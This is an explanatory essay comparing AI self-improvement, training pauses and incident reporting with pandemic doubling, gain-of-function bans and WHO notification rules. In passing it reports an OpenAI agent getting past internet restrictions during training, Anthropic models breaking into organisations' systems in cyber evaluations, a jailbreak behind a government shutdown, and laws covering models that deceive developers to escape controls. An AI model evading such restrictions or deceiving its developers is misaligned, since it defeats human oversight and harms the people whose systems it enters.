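The first doubling takes about seven months, the next five, and the one after that three and a half. Because each doubling takes about 0.7 times as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into two years.

| Years from the start | A if p = 0.5 | A if p = 1 | A if p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
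| 1 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 1.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 1.99 | 4.0 | 7.3 | 40,000 |

For the first six months, the three paths are so close that ordinary measurement error could hide the difference. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a more detailed model to make a similar point, that AI research can become self-amplifying before anyone sees it accelerate. Rapid progress can also have other causes, so a year of it is not proof of self-amplification.

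AI capability can't become infinite, so the equation must stop describing it at some point before the two years are up. The important question is how far capability would rise before then, and that depends on which resources run short.

### Chips, experiments and easy problems

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) apply the same reasoning to algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing power to reach a given level of ability. They use "self-sustaining acceleration" for the case where p is above 1 while the number of researchers and the supply of chips stay fixed. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, p has been well below 1 because ideas become harder to find, so steady progress has required more and more research. AI might be an exception if AI itself supplies the extra research.

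Several shortages could prevent that. Developers need chips to test new ideas, to run the AI systems that propose them and to train the final model. They also need data, electricity and, for now, human judgement about which ideas are worth testing. Speeding up one part of the work is of limited use if another stays slow. For example, if two steps each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI makes one free, the total cost only halves. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates and then stalls when it reaches a step AI cannot yet improve.

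Anthropic has already hit a limit of this kind. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Claude produced more code, human review became the constraint.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps with the apple harvest and has so far picked the low-hanging fruit. The easy improvements run out, much as an epidemic runs out of susceptible people. Epidemiologists can estimate how many susceptible people are left, but nobody knows how many easy improvements remain, and a more capable model may be able to make harder ones.

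The supply of chips also keeps growing. According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. An epidemic has no comparable source of new hosts. A shortage of chips may therefore slow AI research without stopping it, at least while investors keep paying for more.

Another objection is that some knowledge cannot be gained inside a data centre. The essay *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues that an AI system can become a good general problem solver only by working on problems in the real world, which takes time however fast the system thinks. This seems more convincing for running a hospital than for writing software, where a computer can check many answers within seconds. Cunningham and colleagues likewise think AI is more likely to accelerate first in tasks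 with easily checked answers, such as coding and mathematics. That could make cyberattacks much more dangerous even while most of the economy changed slowly.

### Nine percent against fifteen

Cunningham and colleagues also tried to estimate whether the feedback is strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to the research effort, and more research produces better algorithms. The strength of the loop is the product of the strengths of these three links, and that product has to exceed 1 for the acceleration to sustain itself.

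They put the link from research to algorithms at about 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency had both roughly tripled each year. For the link from algorithms to capability they used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score, and arrived at 6.5. The remaining link, x, is how much one extra index point adds to the research effort. The condition is then

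1 × 6.5 × x > 1

so x has to be more than about 0.15. In other words, each additional point would have to make research about 15 percent more productive.

Hardly anyone has measured x directly. As a rough check, the economists compared Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model that scores 16 points lower. Anthropic engineers said in a 2026 survey that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent a point, compounded, whereas 15 percent a point would have produced more than a ninefold gain. The paper concludes that feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" for a self-sustaining acceleration, though they seem to be getting stronger.

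This is less reassuring than it sounds, because 9 percent is an average over more than a year, and the latest models may add much more per point than the early ones did. The fourfold figure is probably too high, which would make the true feedback even weaker. But in a July note published by METR (2026), Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

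*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026) reviews the technical experiments and reaches a similarly cautious conclusion. In limited settings, AI systems have improved the methods they use to improve themselves, but the experiments do not yet show that this self-improvement reliably speeds up.

### A faster year at Anthropic

The newest evidence comes from Anthropic, which in September 2026 published an index of how much of its AI research Claude does. The index runs from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where it works with no human involved. At level 4, Claude "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that the share of work at this level rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. None of the work had reached level 5.

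The figures are Anthropic's own, and according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* the company derived them from Slack messages and other internal records. They measure who does the work rather than how fast the research advances. If Claude took on a quarter of the tasks but people spent as long checking the results as they used to spend on the tasks themselves, the index would rise without the research speeding up.

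METR's reviewers spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. In an assessment published on 5 November, they estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, the estimate was 1.9 times.

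Anthropic had earlier estimated the speed-up at 1.7 times, in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz points out that anyone who looks only at public models can still argue that progress jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace.

METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Staff told the reviewers that Claude mostly assists them and rarely makes important contributions alone.

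The reported doubling is uncertain. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the result ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the reviewers analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when they included other companies' models. The tests also favour tasks with clear answers. METR warns that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later years look fast by comparison.

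Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. An actual doubling of research productivity from one model to another would pass the 15 percent threshold if the newer model scored less than about five points above the older one.

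METR rightly gives these polls very little weight. People answered them quickly, and a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still wait just as long for an experiment to finish. In May, METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size and the framing of its questions.

Even a confirmed doubling would not establish whether p is above 1. On the scale Cunningham and colleagues use, a steady yearly gain in index points means exponential growth, so a steeper gain means that growth has sped up, as it would if p were above 1. But to be self-sustaining, the acceleration would have to continue even if the company added no people or chips, and Anthropic's training compute was still growing during the period. METR ruled out *faster* growth in compute as the explanation, but it did not show that progress would accelerate without any growth in compute.

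One change of pace also cannot show whether another will follow. METR found no sign of a serious shortage of chips, data or new algorithms in the next 12 months, but said it had little confidence in this conclusion and had changed its view several times during the review. The evidence now fits either a temporary spurt or the start of a longer acceleration.

### What 60 days of delay would cost

Suppose a government responds 60 days later than it should have. If infections double every three days, they double 20 times in that period:

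2^20 ≈ 1,000,000

One case becomes about a million, provided the population is large enough and nobody changes their behaviour in the meantime.

For AI, a common measure of capability is the length of task a model can complete, counted in the time a skilled person would need. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts the doubling time of this measure at roughly four months, so 60 days is about half a doubling:

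2^0.5 ≈ 1.4

If the length of task that AI can handle doubled every four months, a developer whose best model could handle 16 hours of work would have one that could handle about 23 after a two-month delay. If progress were twice as fast, task length would still only double during that delay. At the four-month rate, a millionfold increase would take almost seven years.

Twice as many infected patients need roughly twice as many hospital beds, but task length does not measure harm. An increase from 16 hours to 23 might make no difference to public safety, or it might let a model complete a cyberattack that it previously could only start. The number of people using a model can also grow much faster than its ability, because a company can offer a new version to millions of users on the same day.

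Still, the calculation suggests that AI is not always the faster threat. Over a few weeks, an uncontrolled epidemic can grow from a handful of patients to more than a country's hospitals can treat, while the best AI models become only moderately more capable. Health officials therefore need the power to close a school or quarantine travellers within days. A government may have months to set rules about model capabilities, though it will have far less time when a model is already attacking someone's computers. The two risks may well need different emergency powers, but on these figures pandemics need the quicker ones.

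### When speed becomes a difference in kind

Accelerating growth would change this comparison, because the cost of a delay would depend on when it happened. Under exponential growth, 60 days cost the same factor in the first year as in the fifth. In the example with p = 1.5, capability is inversely proportional to the square of the time left before the two-year mark. A 60-day delay at the very start multiplies capability by

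(730 / 670)² ≈ 1.2

The same delay starting 73 days before the mark multiplies it by

(73 / 13)² ≈ 32

By then, a regulator who had learned from early delays that two months hardly matter would be badly wrong. In an epidemic, by contrast, delay does the most harm early on, while nearly everyone is still susceptible. If p is above 1 and no shortage interrupts growth for several doublings, AI would differ from a pandemic in kind, and rules that governments review on a fixed schedule would suit it poorly. METR's findings make this more plausible than it looked in early 2026, but they do not show that it is happening.

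Rules can also fall behind a hazard that isn't accelerating if it changes enough in the time it takes to revise them. Influenza viruses change enough that manufacturers regularly update the vaccine, and they can keep up because health agencies have a standing system for choosing the new strains. AI developers change their products faster. According to the Indian Express, Anthropic finished training two more unreleased models between August and October, roughly the period of METR's review. METR saw results for them, but a law that took two years to amend would have been written for models several generations older.

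This problem is more immediate than an intelligence explosion and easier to solve. Legislators can write capability thresholds into law, including one for how much a model speeds up AI research, so that stricter duties apply without an amendment when a model crosses a threshold. Public health plans already work this way when they tie restrictions to infection rates or hospital admissions instead of a date. Such rules would still fail if a new model were dangerous in a way nobody had thought to measure.

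Measuring how much AI speeds up research also requires data that only the companies hold. Cunningham and colleagues ask developers to publish how fast their algorithms improve, how they divide research spending between staff and different uses of chips, and what share of technical advances AI produces. Companies may refuse to publish some of this, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's assessment, but they could share the figures confidentially with a regulator.

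It would need them from every leading developer. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* finds that when organizations share improvements, AI research as a whole can become self-amplifying even if no single organization's research is. Similarly, an outbreak that would die out in either of two towns alone can persist if people travel between them.

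## Pauses in gain-of-function research and pauses in AI training

AI research may be starting to speed itself up, and one response is to pause part of it until safeguards catch up. Virologists have argued over similar pauses in gain-of-function research since 2011. The term covers any experiment that gives an organism new or stronger properties, but the disputed ones make pathogens more transmissible or more harmful. The U.S. government now refuses to fund the most dangerous of these experiments. AI companies also paused some of their work in 2026, but they decided for themselves what to stop and when to resume.

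### From the ferret experiments to a funding ban

In 2011, two teams investigated whether H5N1 bird flu could evolve to spread between mammals. The virus had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from one person to another. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin each produced a modified virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. The U.S. National Institutes of Health (NIH) helped fund both projects. A U.S. advisory board asked the teams to leave key details out of their papers but later withdrew its objection, and both papers appeared in full in 2012.

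| Year | Measure | What it covered | Who enforced it | What it achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Researchers' moratorium | Work to make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals | Nobody; 39 researchers signed it | A halt of about a year while governments wrote rules |
| 2014 | U.S. funding pause | Work expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or transmissible in mammals | NIH, through its grants | Stopped 21 projects, though NIH later exempted 10 |
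| 2017 | Review framework | Enhanced pathogens that could cause a pandemic | The U.S. health department | Three project reviews in about five years |
| 2024 | Oversight policy | A wider range of pathogens and experiments | Research institutions and funding agencies | Little, because an executive order soon overtook it |
| 2025 | Executive Order 14292 | Dangerous gain-of-function research at home and abroad | Funding agencies | Suspended federal funding |
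| 2026 | Funding ban | Research that risks any of seven outcomes | Funding agencies, advised by an independent panel | Too new to judge |

The 2012 moratorium held largely because so few laboratories did this research. The leaders of both ferret teams signed it. They had planned to stop for 60 days but resumed after about a year, once several governments had settled their rules.

The 2014 pause followed accidents at U.S. government laboratories, including one that may have exposed CDC staff to live anthrax. In 2017, NIH replaced the pause with case-by-case review, which required funding agencies to refer risky projects to a panel. The agencies referred very few, and the panel approved further H5N1 work by both teams that had made the virus transmissible between ferrets.

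The 2024 policy was meant to close such gaps. In *Headwinds and harm*, Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who writes weekly essays for the campaign group Biosafety Now, calls it a step towards biosafety but not a strong document. President Trump signed the executive order on 5 May 2025, a day before the policy was due to take effect. According to Think Global Health, the order also tightened oversight of high-containment laboratories and called for new governance of privately funded experiments. Officials had 120 days to write a replacement policy but took more than 14 months.

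The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), bans federal funding for research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the result could also seriously harm society. The outcomes include making an agent more harmful or easier to spread, helping it resist treatment, and recreating an extinct one. Applicants must state in writing whether their project could meet this definition. If it could, a committee at their institution weighs the risks and benefits. An independent panel then checks that the planned work will stay outside the ban, normally within 90 days.

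Scientists who break the rules can lose their current funding and up to five years of future funding. Institutions must also certify compliance under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses and gives whistleblowers a share. The panel may audit up to a quarter of scientists' statements that their work is not covered.

Institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their committees. The 2025 suspension continues until the new reviews are running, even for projects the panel might eventually approve.

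### Pauses that AI companies chose

The best-known call for an AI pause came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. They wanted a pause that outsiders could verify, and they wanted governments to impose one if companies refused. No leading company is known to have stopped a training run in response, and Musk announced a new AI company of his own that July.

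In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if a model's abilities outran the company's safeguards. It removed this pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A pledge with that condition is easiest to keep when competition is weak, which is also when a pause is least needed to slow a race.

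The pauses of summer 2026 followed security failures. According to the newsletter *Five Things* (2026), Anthropic halted all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, four days before it notified the organizations whose systems its models had broken into. It later paused some of its riskier training environments for several weeks. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of its frontier training and moved resources to safety work after the Hugging Face break-in. That pause lasted two weeks, although OpenAI held back its largest planned run until 28 August.

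In September, an OpenAI agent got past internet restrictions during a training run. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that the company then paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could operate software tools.

In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) compared the lull in August to a yellow flag in Formula 1, when drivers must slow down and may not overtake. He pointed out that AI companies had no such formal agreement, so any of them could have sped up again without breaking a rule.

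Pressure for such an agreement also came from inside the industry. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter addressed to the U.S. government rather than to their employers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed only to the first step, the one it could take alone.

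On 30 November, Amodei announced a longer delay, putting off pre-training of Anthropic's next model until January at the earliest. In pre-training, a model learns its basic abilities from a large body of data. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) attributes the delay to safety and security concerns. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) adds that Amodei denied that any incident had caused it. Dozens of engineers had already moved from improving the models' abilities to safety and related tasks, and more than 100 other employees were following them. The company had also fixed over 18,000 internal security flaws.

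Amodei promised to extend the delay if security had not improved enough by January. The delay resembles a laboratory's preparation for a dangerous experiment more closely than the summer's pauses did, because the work on safeguards comes before the model exists.

### Public grants and private capital

The U.S. government could stop much gain-of-function research by refusing to fund it, because most university virologists depend on public grants. The funding also gives it some influence over privately funded work. Institutions that receive any federal money for life sciences must report their privately funded gain-of-function projects once a year, while those that receive none are only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar rules. The government acknowledges that stopping all gain-of-function research would require further legislation.

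AI companies depend far less on public grants. According to UA.News, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, which is more than NIH's annual budget. A threat to withdraw research grants would therefore put little pressure on it.

Governments have other ways to stop a private company, however. According to the newsletter *AI #173*, the White House shut down Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 by imposing export controls. Officials said the reason was a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. The shutdown was much faster than any measure in the history of gain-of-function policy, but it stopped people from using finished models. Export controls determine who may receive a technology and are not designed to judge whether a company should train a new model.

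The difference between public and private funding only partly separates AI from biology, because the ban also leaves out virology laboratories that take no federal money. A government that wants a dependable pause in either kind of private work needs a law.

### Deciding what has to stop

Regulators also have to define what a ban covers. Wain-Hobson thinks this is easy in virology. In one essay, he dismisses the claim that scientists cannot tell dangerous gain-of-function work from the rest: "if you're smart enough to be awarded NIH funding, you know." In another, he argues that the ferret teams used ordinary techniques and chose to make a harmful virus, when a harmless one that spreads could also have shown that bird flu can adapt to mammals. If he is right, a regulator can forbid making harmful viruses without restricting the techniques.

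The same essay gives a reason to doubt this, as Wain-Hobson points out that a virus's behavior is hard to predict from its genes. Scientists may therefore not know whether an experiment will produce what they intend. The 2026 policy deals with this by adding a category of "potential" dangerous research, for projects in which experts would see a more than trivial chance of a forbidden outcome. The panel exists mainly to judge these uncertain cases.

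AI developers are much less able to develop one ability without another. The skills used to repair software flaws can also be used to exploit them, so a regulator could ban training aimed at cyberattacks and models might still be capable of carrying them out. Proposals for AI pauses therefore usually target general stages of development, such as pre-training, or all models above a certain level.

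The limits of a pause in AI training are hard to set well. The 2023 open letter called for a pause on training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", but there was no agreed way to measure that. A limit on computing power would be measurable but would miss improvements that make small models more capable. Anthropic's current delay covers the pre-training of one model, while smaller research projects continue. Amodei acknowledges that this research will make up some of the lost time.

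Separating dangerous from useful work is therefore harder in AI, and better-drafted rules probably will not remove the difficulty. It matters less for a short pause than for a permanent ban, because a short pause can be broad without much loss.

### Rivals, other countries and proof

Suppose the leading developer pauses for P weeks and its closest rival is L weeks behind. If the rival keeps its pace, the most capable model in the world arrives later by

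min(P, L)

that is, by whichever number is smaller. A six-week pause by a company with a two-week lead delays the frontier by two weeks and costs the company first place. With a ten-week lead, the same pause delays the frontier by the full six weeks and leaves the company four weeks ahead. A pause by a company that is already behind does not delay the frontier at all. If every leading developer stops together, the delay is P whatever their leads are.

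This explains why Anthropic made pausing conditional on having a significant lead, and why Amodei wants a law that binds everyone. It also means that a six-week pause by one company achieves little. If the length of task that AI can handle doubles every four months, it grows by just over a quarter in six weeks.

A company that pauses AI training alone still benefits, because a model it has not trained cannot escape and its staff can use the time to improve security. Similarly, if ten virology laboratories ran equal risks of a leak and one stopped while the others continued, the total risk would fall by about a tenth.

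The two kinds of pause differ more in what those who stop could lose. Influenza researchers who paused in 2012 risked losing a publication to a competitor, while AI companies risk losing customers. Hornstein reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI 'Pacing' Spooks Some Startup Customers* that the pledges to slow down have already unsettled some customers.

Work can also move abroad. Wain-Hobson's *Caring, the problem within* notes that European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia have not followed the American ban. The U.S. government can stop paying for experiments in Rotterdam, but it cannot forbid Dutch scientists to do them with Dutch money. Similarly, an American law on AI training would not bind Chinese developers.

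Large training runs are probably easier to detect than risky virology because they need thousands of specialized chips and a great deal of electricity, while a virus experiment can take place in a laboratory that looks like many others. This advantage is smaller for later stages of training, which can need less computing power and look from outside like ordinary use of a data centre.

Checking that a company has stopped therefore requires access to its records. The American biology policy relies on written statements, audits and the threat of penalties. The five principles for federal law that Amodei set out on 30 November include embedded assessors, who are independent experts with the same access as employees. He also wants companies to assess risks before each new training run and undergo mandatory outside testing, and he wants a regulator to be able to ban the release of a model that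 proves too dangerous.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than people an AI system may become. Such limits would be harder to check than a halt in pre-training, because inspectors would need an agreed way to measure intelligence beyond the human level.

### Two alarms about work that has not yet caused a disaster

*Regulate or die!* (Honigsbaum, 2026) compares warnings about superintelligent AI with warnings about gain-of-function experiments. Both technologies can do great good and great harm, and in both fields some of the people closest to the work have asked for limits. Honigsbaum takes no position on whether the warnings are exaggerated. He mentions the old suspicion that such warnings are marketing, but also points out that the lack of a biological disaster so far does not mean one will never happen.

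Honigsbaum focuses on fears that AI could help create pandemic viruses. Amodei had raised these fears in his September essay, with examples of suspected misuse. Several scientists thought Amodei was overreacting. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, called the current effect of chatbots on biosecurity risk "modest". Rasmussen accused AI companies of invoking imaginary bioweapons to distract people from the safety of their own products. Honigsbaum notes that turning a virus design into a weapon also takes an advanced laboratory and people willing to do dangerous work.

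This is a good reason to expect some delay between an alarming biological result and a disaster. It is a weaker reason to expect one with AI systems that attack computers, because they can carry out the attack themselves. Alarms about AI therefore resemble alarms about biology more when AI might help make a pathogen than when the AI system itself is the danger.

Wain-Hobson instead thinks the decisive factor is how much institutional resistance a warning meets, which he calls headwinds. Senior NIH officials defended the ferret research, and he says it took 13 years to control dangerous gain-of-function work. By contrast, warnings about mirror life met little resistance. A mirror organism would be made of mirror images of the molecules in natural life, and scientists fear that immune systems would fail to recognize it. Researchers published their concerns in 2024, before anyone could build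 such an organism, and the 2026 policy already bans federal funding for creating one.

By this measure, AI looks more like bird flu research than like mirror life, because companies have invested heavily in continuing. Yet AI executives are now asking for a law, whereas virologists kept their dispute largely among themselves until COVID-19, according to *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* in The New Atlantis. A company's call for regulation makes the subject harder for legislators to avoid, though it does not commit the company to accepting whatever rules emerge.

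### The complaint that bans stop useful work

Many infectious disease experts think the American ban goes too far. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports warnings that restricting carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks. In an August article that Wain-Hobson criticizes, W. Ian Lipkin and Baruch Fischhoff argue that the research helps scientists detect, prevent and treat pandemic diseases. They also warn that closing laboratories does lasting damage, because staff disperse and equipment and specimens decay.

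Wain-Hobson replies that the policy bans only dangerous gain-of-function research and leaves the rest of virology alone. He sees no public benefit from the dangerous experiments and asks for one example that led to a diagnostic test, drug or vaccine. He bases his position on the principle "do no harm", which 65 science academies endorsed in a 2005 statement on biosecurity.

Defenders of the ferret research say that its results help health agencies judge which bird flu strains deserve close attention, though this benefit may not have justified the risk. The critics' best point is that the ban may cover useful work. One of its seven outcomes is a change in which animals a virus can infect, and scientists sometimes adapt viruses to mice to test vaccines. The policy exempts essential medical countermeasures and allows reviews within 30 days in emergencies, but a cautious university might still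 drop a useful project rather than risk five years without federal funding.

Part of this complaint also applies to AI. A long halt to general training would delay medical and scientific uses along with dangerous ones, and a regulator could not easily exempt the beneficial uses in advance. Amodei expects AI to help cure most major diseases. If he is right, many people could die because a pause of several years delayed those cures, even if the pause also prevented a catastrophe.

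The worry about lost expertise applies less to AI. Anthropic's delay has moved engineers to safety work, and no laboratory has to close. People can also keep using existing models for medicine or software while a company delays training the next one. A virologist whose experiment is banned may have no comparable substitute. A short pause in AI training can therefore be broader than a ban on virology experiments and still do less damage.

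The virologist Kristian Andersen worries that companies such as Anthropic can decide which biological research is too dangerous and then shut it down by refusing service. In *Anthropic Park 2*, Wain-Hobson welcomes a company's willingness to flag suspicious work and doubts that academics would judge such work better.

Andersen's concern applies even if the companies judge well. The American panel must publish its members' names and report each year on its recommendations, so scientists can at least see who is judging their work. AI companies have no such obligation to researchers whose requests they block, and for now Anthropic alone will decide whether its training resumes in January.

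## Disease notification, the WHO treaty and the reporting of AI incidents

A government cannot order a pause or respond to an accident until it learns what has happened. For disease, the duty to tell other countries comes from the International Health Regulations, a binding agreement among nearly all states. WHO's members rewrote the regulations in 2005 after the SARS epidemic. The first comparable duties for developers of general-purpose AI took effect only in 2025, and they differ from the health rules in what triggers a report and how quickly it is due.

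### From a local case to an international emergency

The process starts when a doctor or laboratory sees something unusual and tells local health officials. If the report looks urgent, national officials have 48 hours to assess it, using a flow chart in Annex 2 of the Regulations. The chart, *Decision Instrument for the Assessment and Notification of Events*, lists four diseases that countries must always notify: smallpox, polio caused by wild virus, SARS, and human influenza of a new subtype. For other events, including diseases that nobody has identified yet, officials answer four questions:

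- Is the impact on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on international travel or trade?

If the answer to any two is yes, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment. It does so through its National Focal Point, an office that must be reachable at all times. Under the UK government's *International Health Regulations 2005 UK National Focal Point communications protocol*, Britain's office may also discuss a strongly suspected case with WHO before a laboratory has confirmed it.

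The duty to notify applies whatever the source of the event. According to WHO's regional office for the Americas, it covers chemical, biological, radioactive and unknown causes (PAHO, 2023). It would therefore also cover an outbreak that somebody started with help from an AI model.

WHO staff can follow up unofficial reports, such as local news, without waiting for governments, and can ask the country concerned to verify them. The Pan American Health Organization (PAHO) reports monthly averages of 1,000 relevant signals, 35 new events and 5 rapid risk assessments.

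WHO's director-general then decides whether to declare a "public health emergency of international concern", after hearing from a committee of experts and the affected country. A declaration comes with temporary recommendations, for example on travel or testing. Governments may ignore them, and WHO cannot fine a country for doing so or for failing to report.

The 24-hour limit is weaker than it sounds, because the 24 hours start only when officials finish their assessment. During talks on amending the Regulations, India, New Zealand and the United States proposed adding a 48-hour limit on assessment to the article on notification (WHO, 2023). The amended article, as published by the Council of the EU, has no such limit. The 48 hours appear only in an annex on the capacities that countries should have.

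WHO's members adopted the amendments in June 2024. The O'Neill Institute's *India and the IHR Amendments* describes the main additions. The director-general can now declare a "pandemic emergency", a higher level of alert for infectious diseases that spread widely and could overwhelm health systems. Each country must name an authority to coordinate its work under the Regulations, and a new committee of member states oversees implementation but cannot punish anyone. The changes took effect on 19 September 2025 for every country that had not rejected them.

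### The first weeks of COVID-19

In the last days of December 2019, doctors in Wuhan told local officials about patients with an unusual pneumonia. WHO learned of the outbreak on 31 December when its staff found a notice on the website of Wuhan's health commission, rather than through a notification. Services that scan the internet for signs of outbreaks also detected it. WHO asked China for information the next day and received it on 3 January, although the Regulations allow only 24 hours for a first reply.

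Other information came late. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus about a week before a team in Shanghai published the genome on 11 January. Police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for warning his colleagues. Chinese officials did not confirm until 20 January that the disease was spreading between people.

WHO's decision was also slow. Its expert committee met on 22 and 23 January but could not agree, and the director-general did not declare an emergency until 30 January. If infections were doubling every three days, they grew about fivefold in that week. Many governments then took few precautions until March because the declaration did not oblige them to do more.

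The failures began when a government had to report on itself, and continued after WHO had the information. WHO's independent search for outbreaks worked much better, detecting this one within days of the doctors' reports.

### A treaty that countries cannot yet sign

WHO's member states adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement at the World Health Assembly on 20 May 2025. The International Health Regulations mainly govern how countries detect and report outbreaks, while the agreement also covers prevention and the sharing of vaccines, tests and treatments. The agreement binds only countries that ratify it, whereas amendments to the Regulations bind every country that does not reject them in time (South Centre, 2025).

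No country can do that yet, because the annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing is missing. Under that annex, countries would quickly hand over samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and get a fair share of the products that companies develop from them. Under the main text, participating manufacturers would aim to make 20 percent of their output of these products available to WHO during a pandemic, at least half of it as a donation.

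The negotiators had hoped to finish the annex by May 2026. When they failed, they asked for up to another year, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026). The Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* reports that richer countries want companies to have anonymous access to genetic sequences. Poorer countries object that nobody could then trace which company had used a sequence and owed something in return.

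African countries have proposed that samples and data stay with the country or region that collected them. A manufacturer would need to accept an access agreement and sign a benefit-sharing contract with WHO before using them. In September, countries were still discussing which pathogens the annex should cover and which laboratories and databases should take part, according to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026).

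The negotiators met again in November but did not finish. The new target is May 2027 (WHO, 2026, *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*). At the opening of the November meeting, Pakistan's delegate argued that countries will share quickly "when they can see what comes back" (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*).

In January 2025 the United States gave WHO a year's notice of its withdrawal and stopped taking part in the talks on the pandemic agreement. It also formally rejected the 2024 amendments to the International Health Regulations, so at most the older version still applies to it. A few other countries rejected the amendments too, mainly on grounds of national sovereignty. South Centre considers these rejections misguided.

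### What AI developers have to report

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, which most leading developers have signed, sets reporting deadlines measured in days. Two US state laws also require incident reporting: California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027.

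| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Health Regulations | Any of four listed diseases, or two yeses to the four questions | 24 hours after assessment | WHO |
| EU AI Act | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
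| EU code of practice | The same, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other harm | The same |
| California's SB 53 | Injury or death from loss of control or from tampering with or theft of a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model that deceives its developer to escape controls in a way that makes catastrophe more likely | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services or, in the 24-hour case, a suitable authority such as the police |
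| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents, defined much as in California | 72 hours after determining that one occurred | An office in the Department of Financial Services |

The AI rules set longer deadlines than the health rules, but the difference in what triggers a report matters more. Annex 2 covers events that *might* become an emergency, so a country should notify WHO of a few unusual pneumonia cases before many people die. The AI laws mostly require reports only after harm has occurred. The main exceptions are the code's category of cybersecurity breaches and California's category of models that deceive their developers. Lawmakers could remove the difference in triggers by amending the definitions, and it isn't evidence for or against AI being a special kind of hazard.

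Reporting requirements are also patchy. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no federal law in the United States specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government, and that bills to change this have stalled in Congress. The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 does not require them to report to regulators either.

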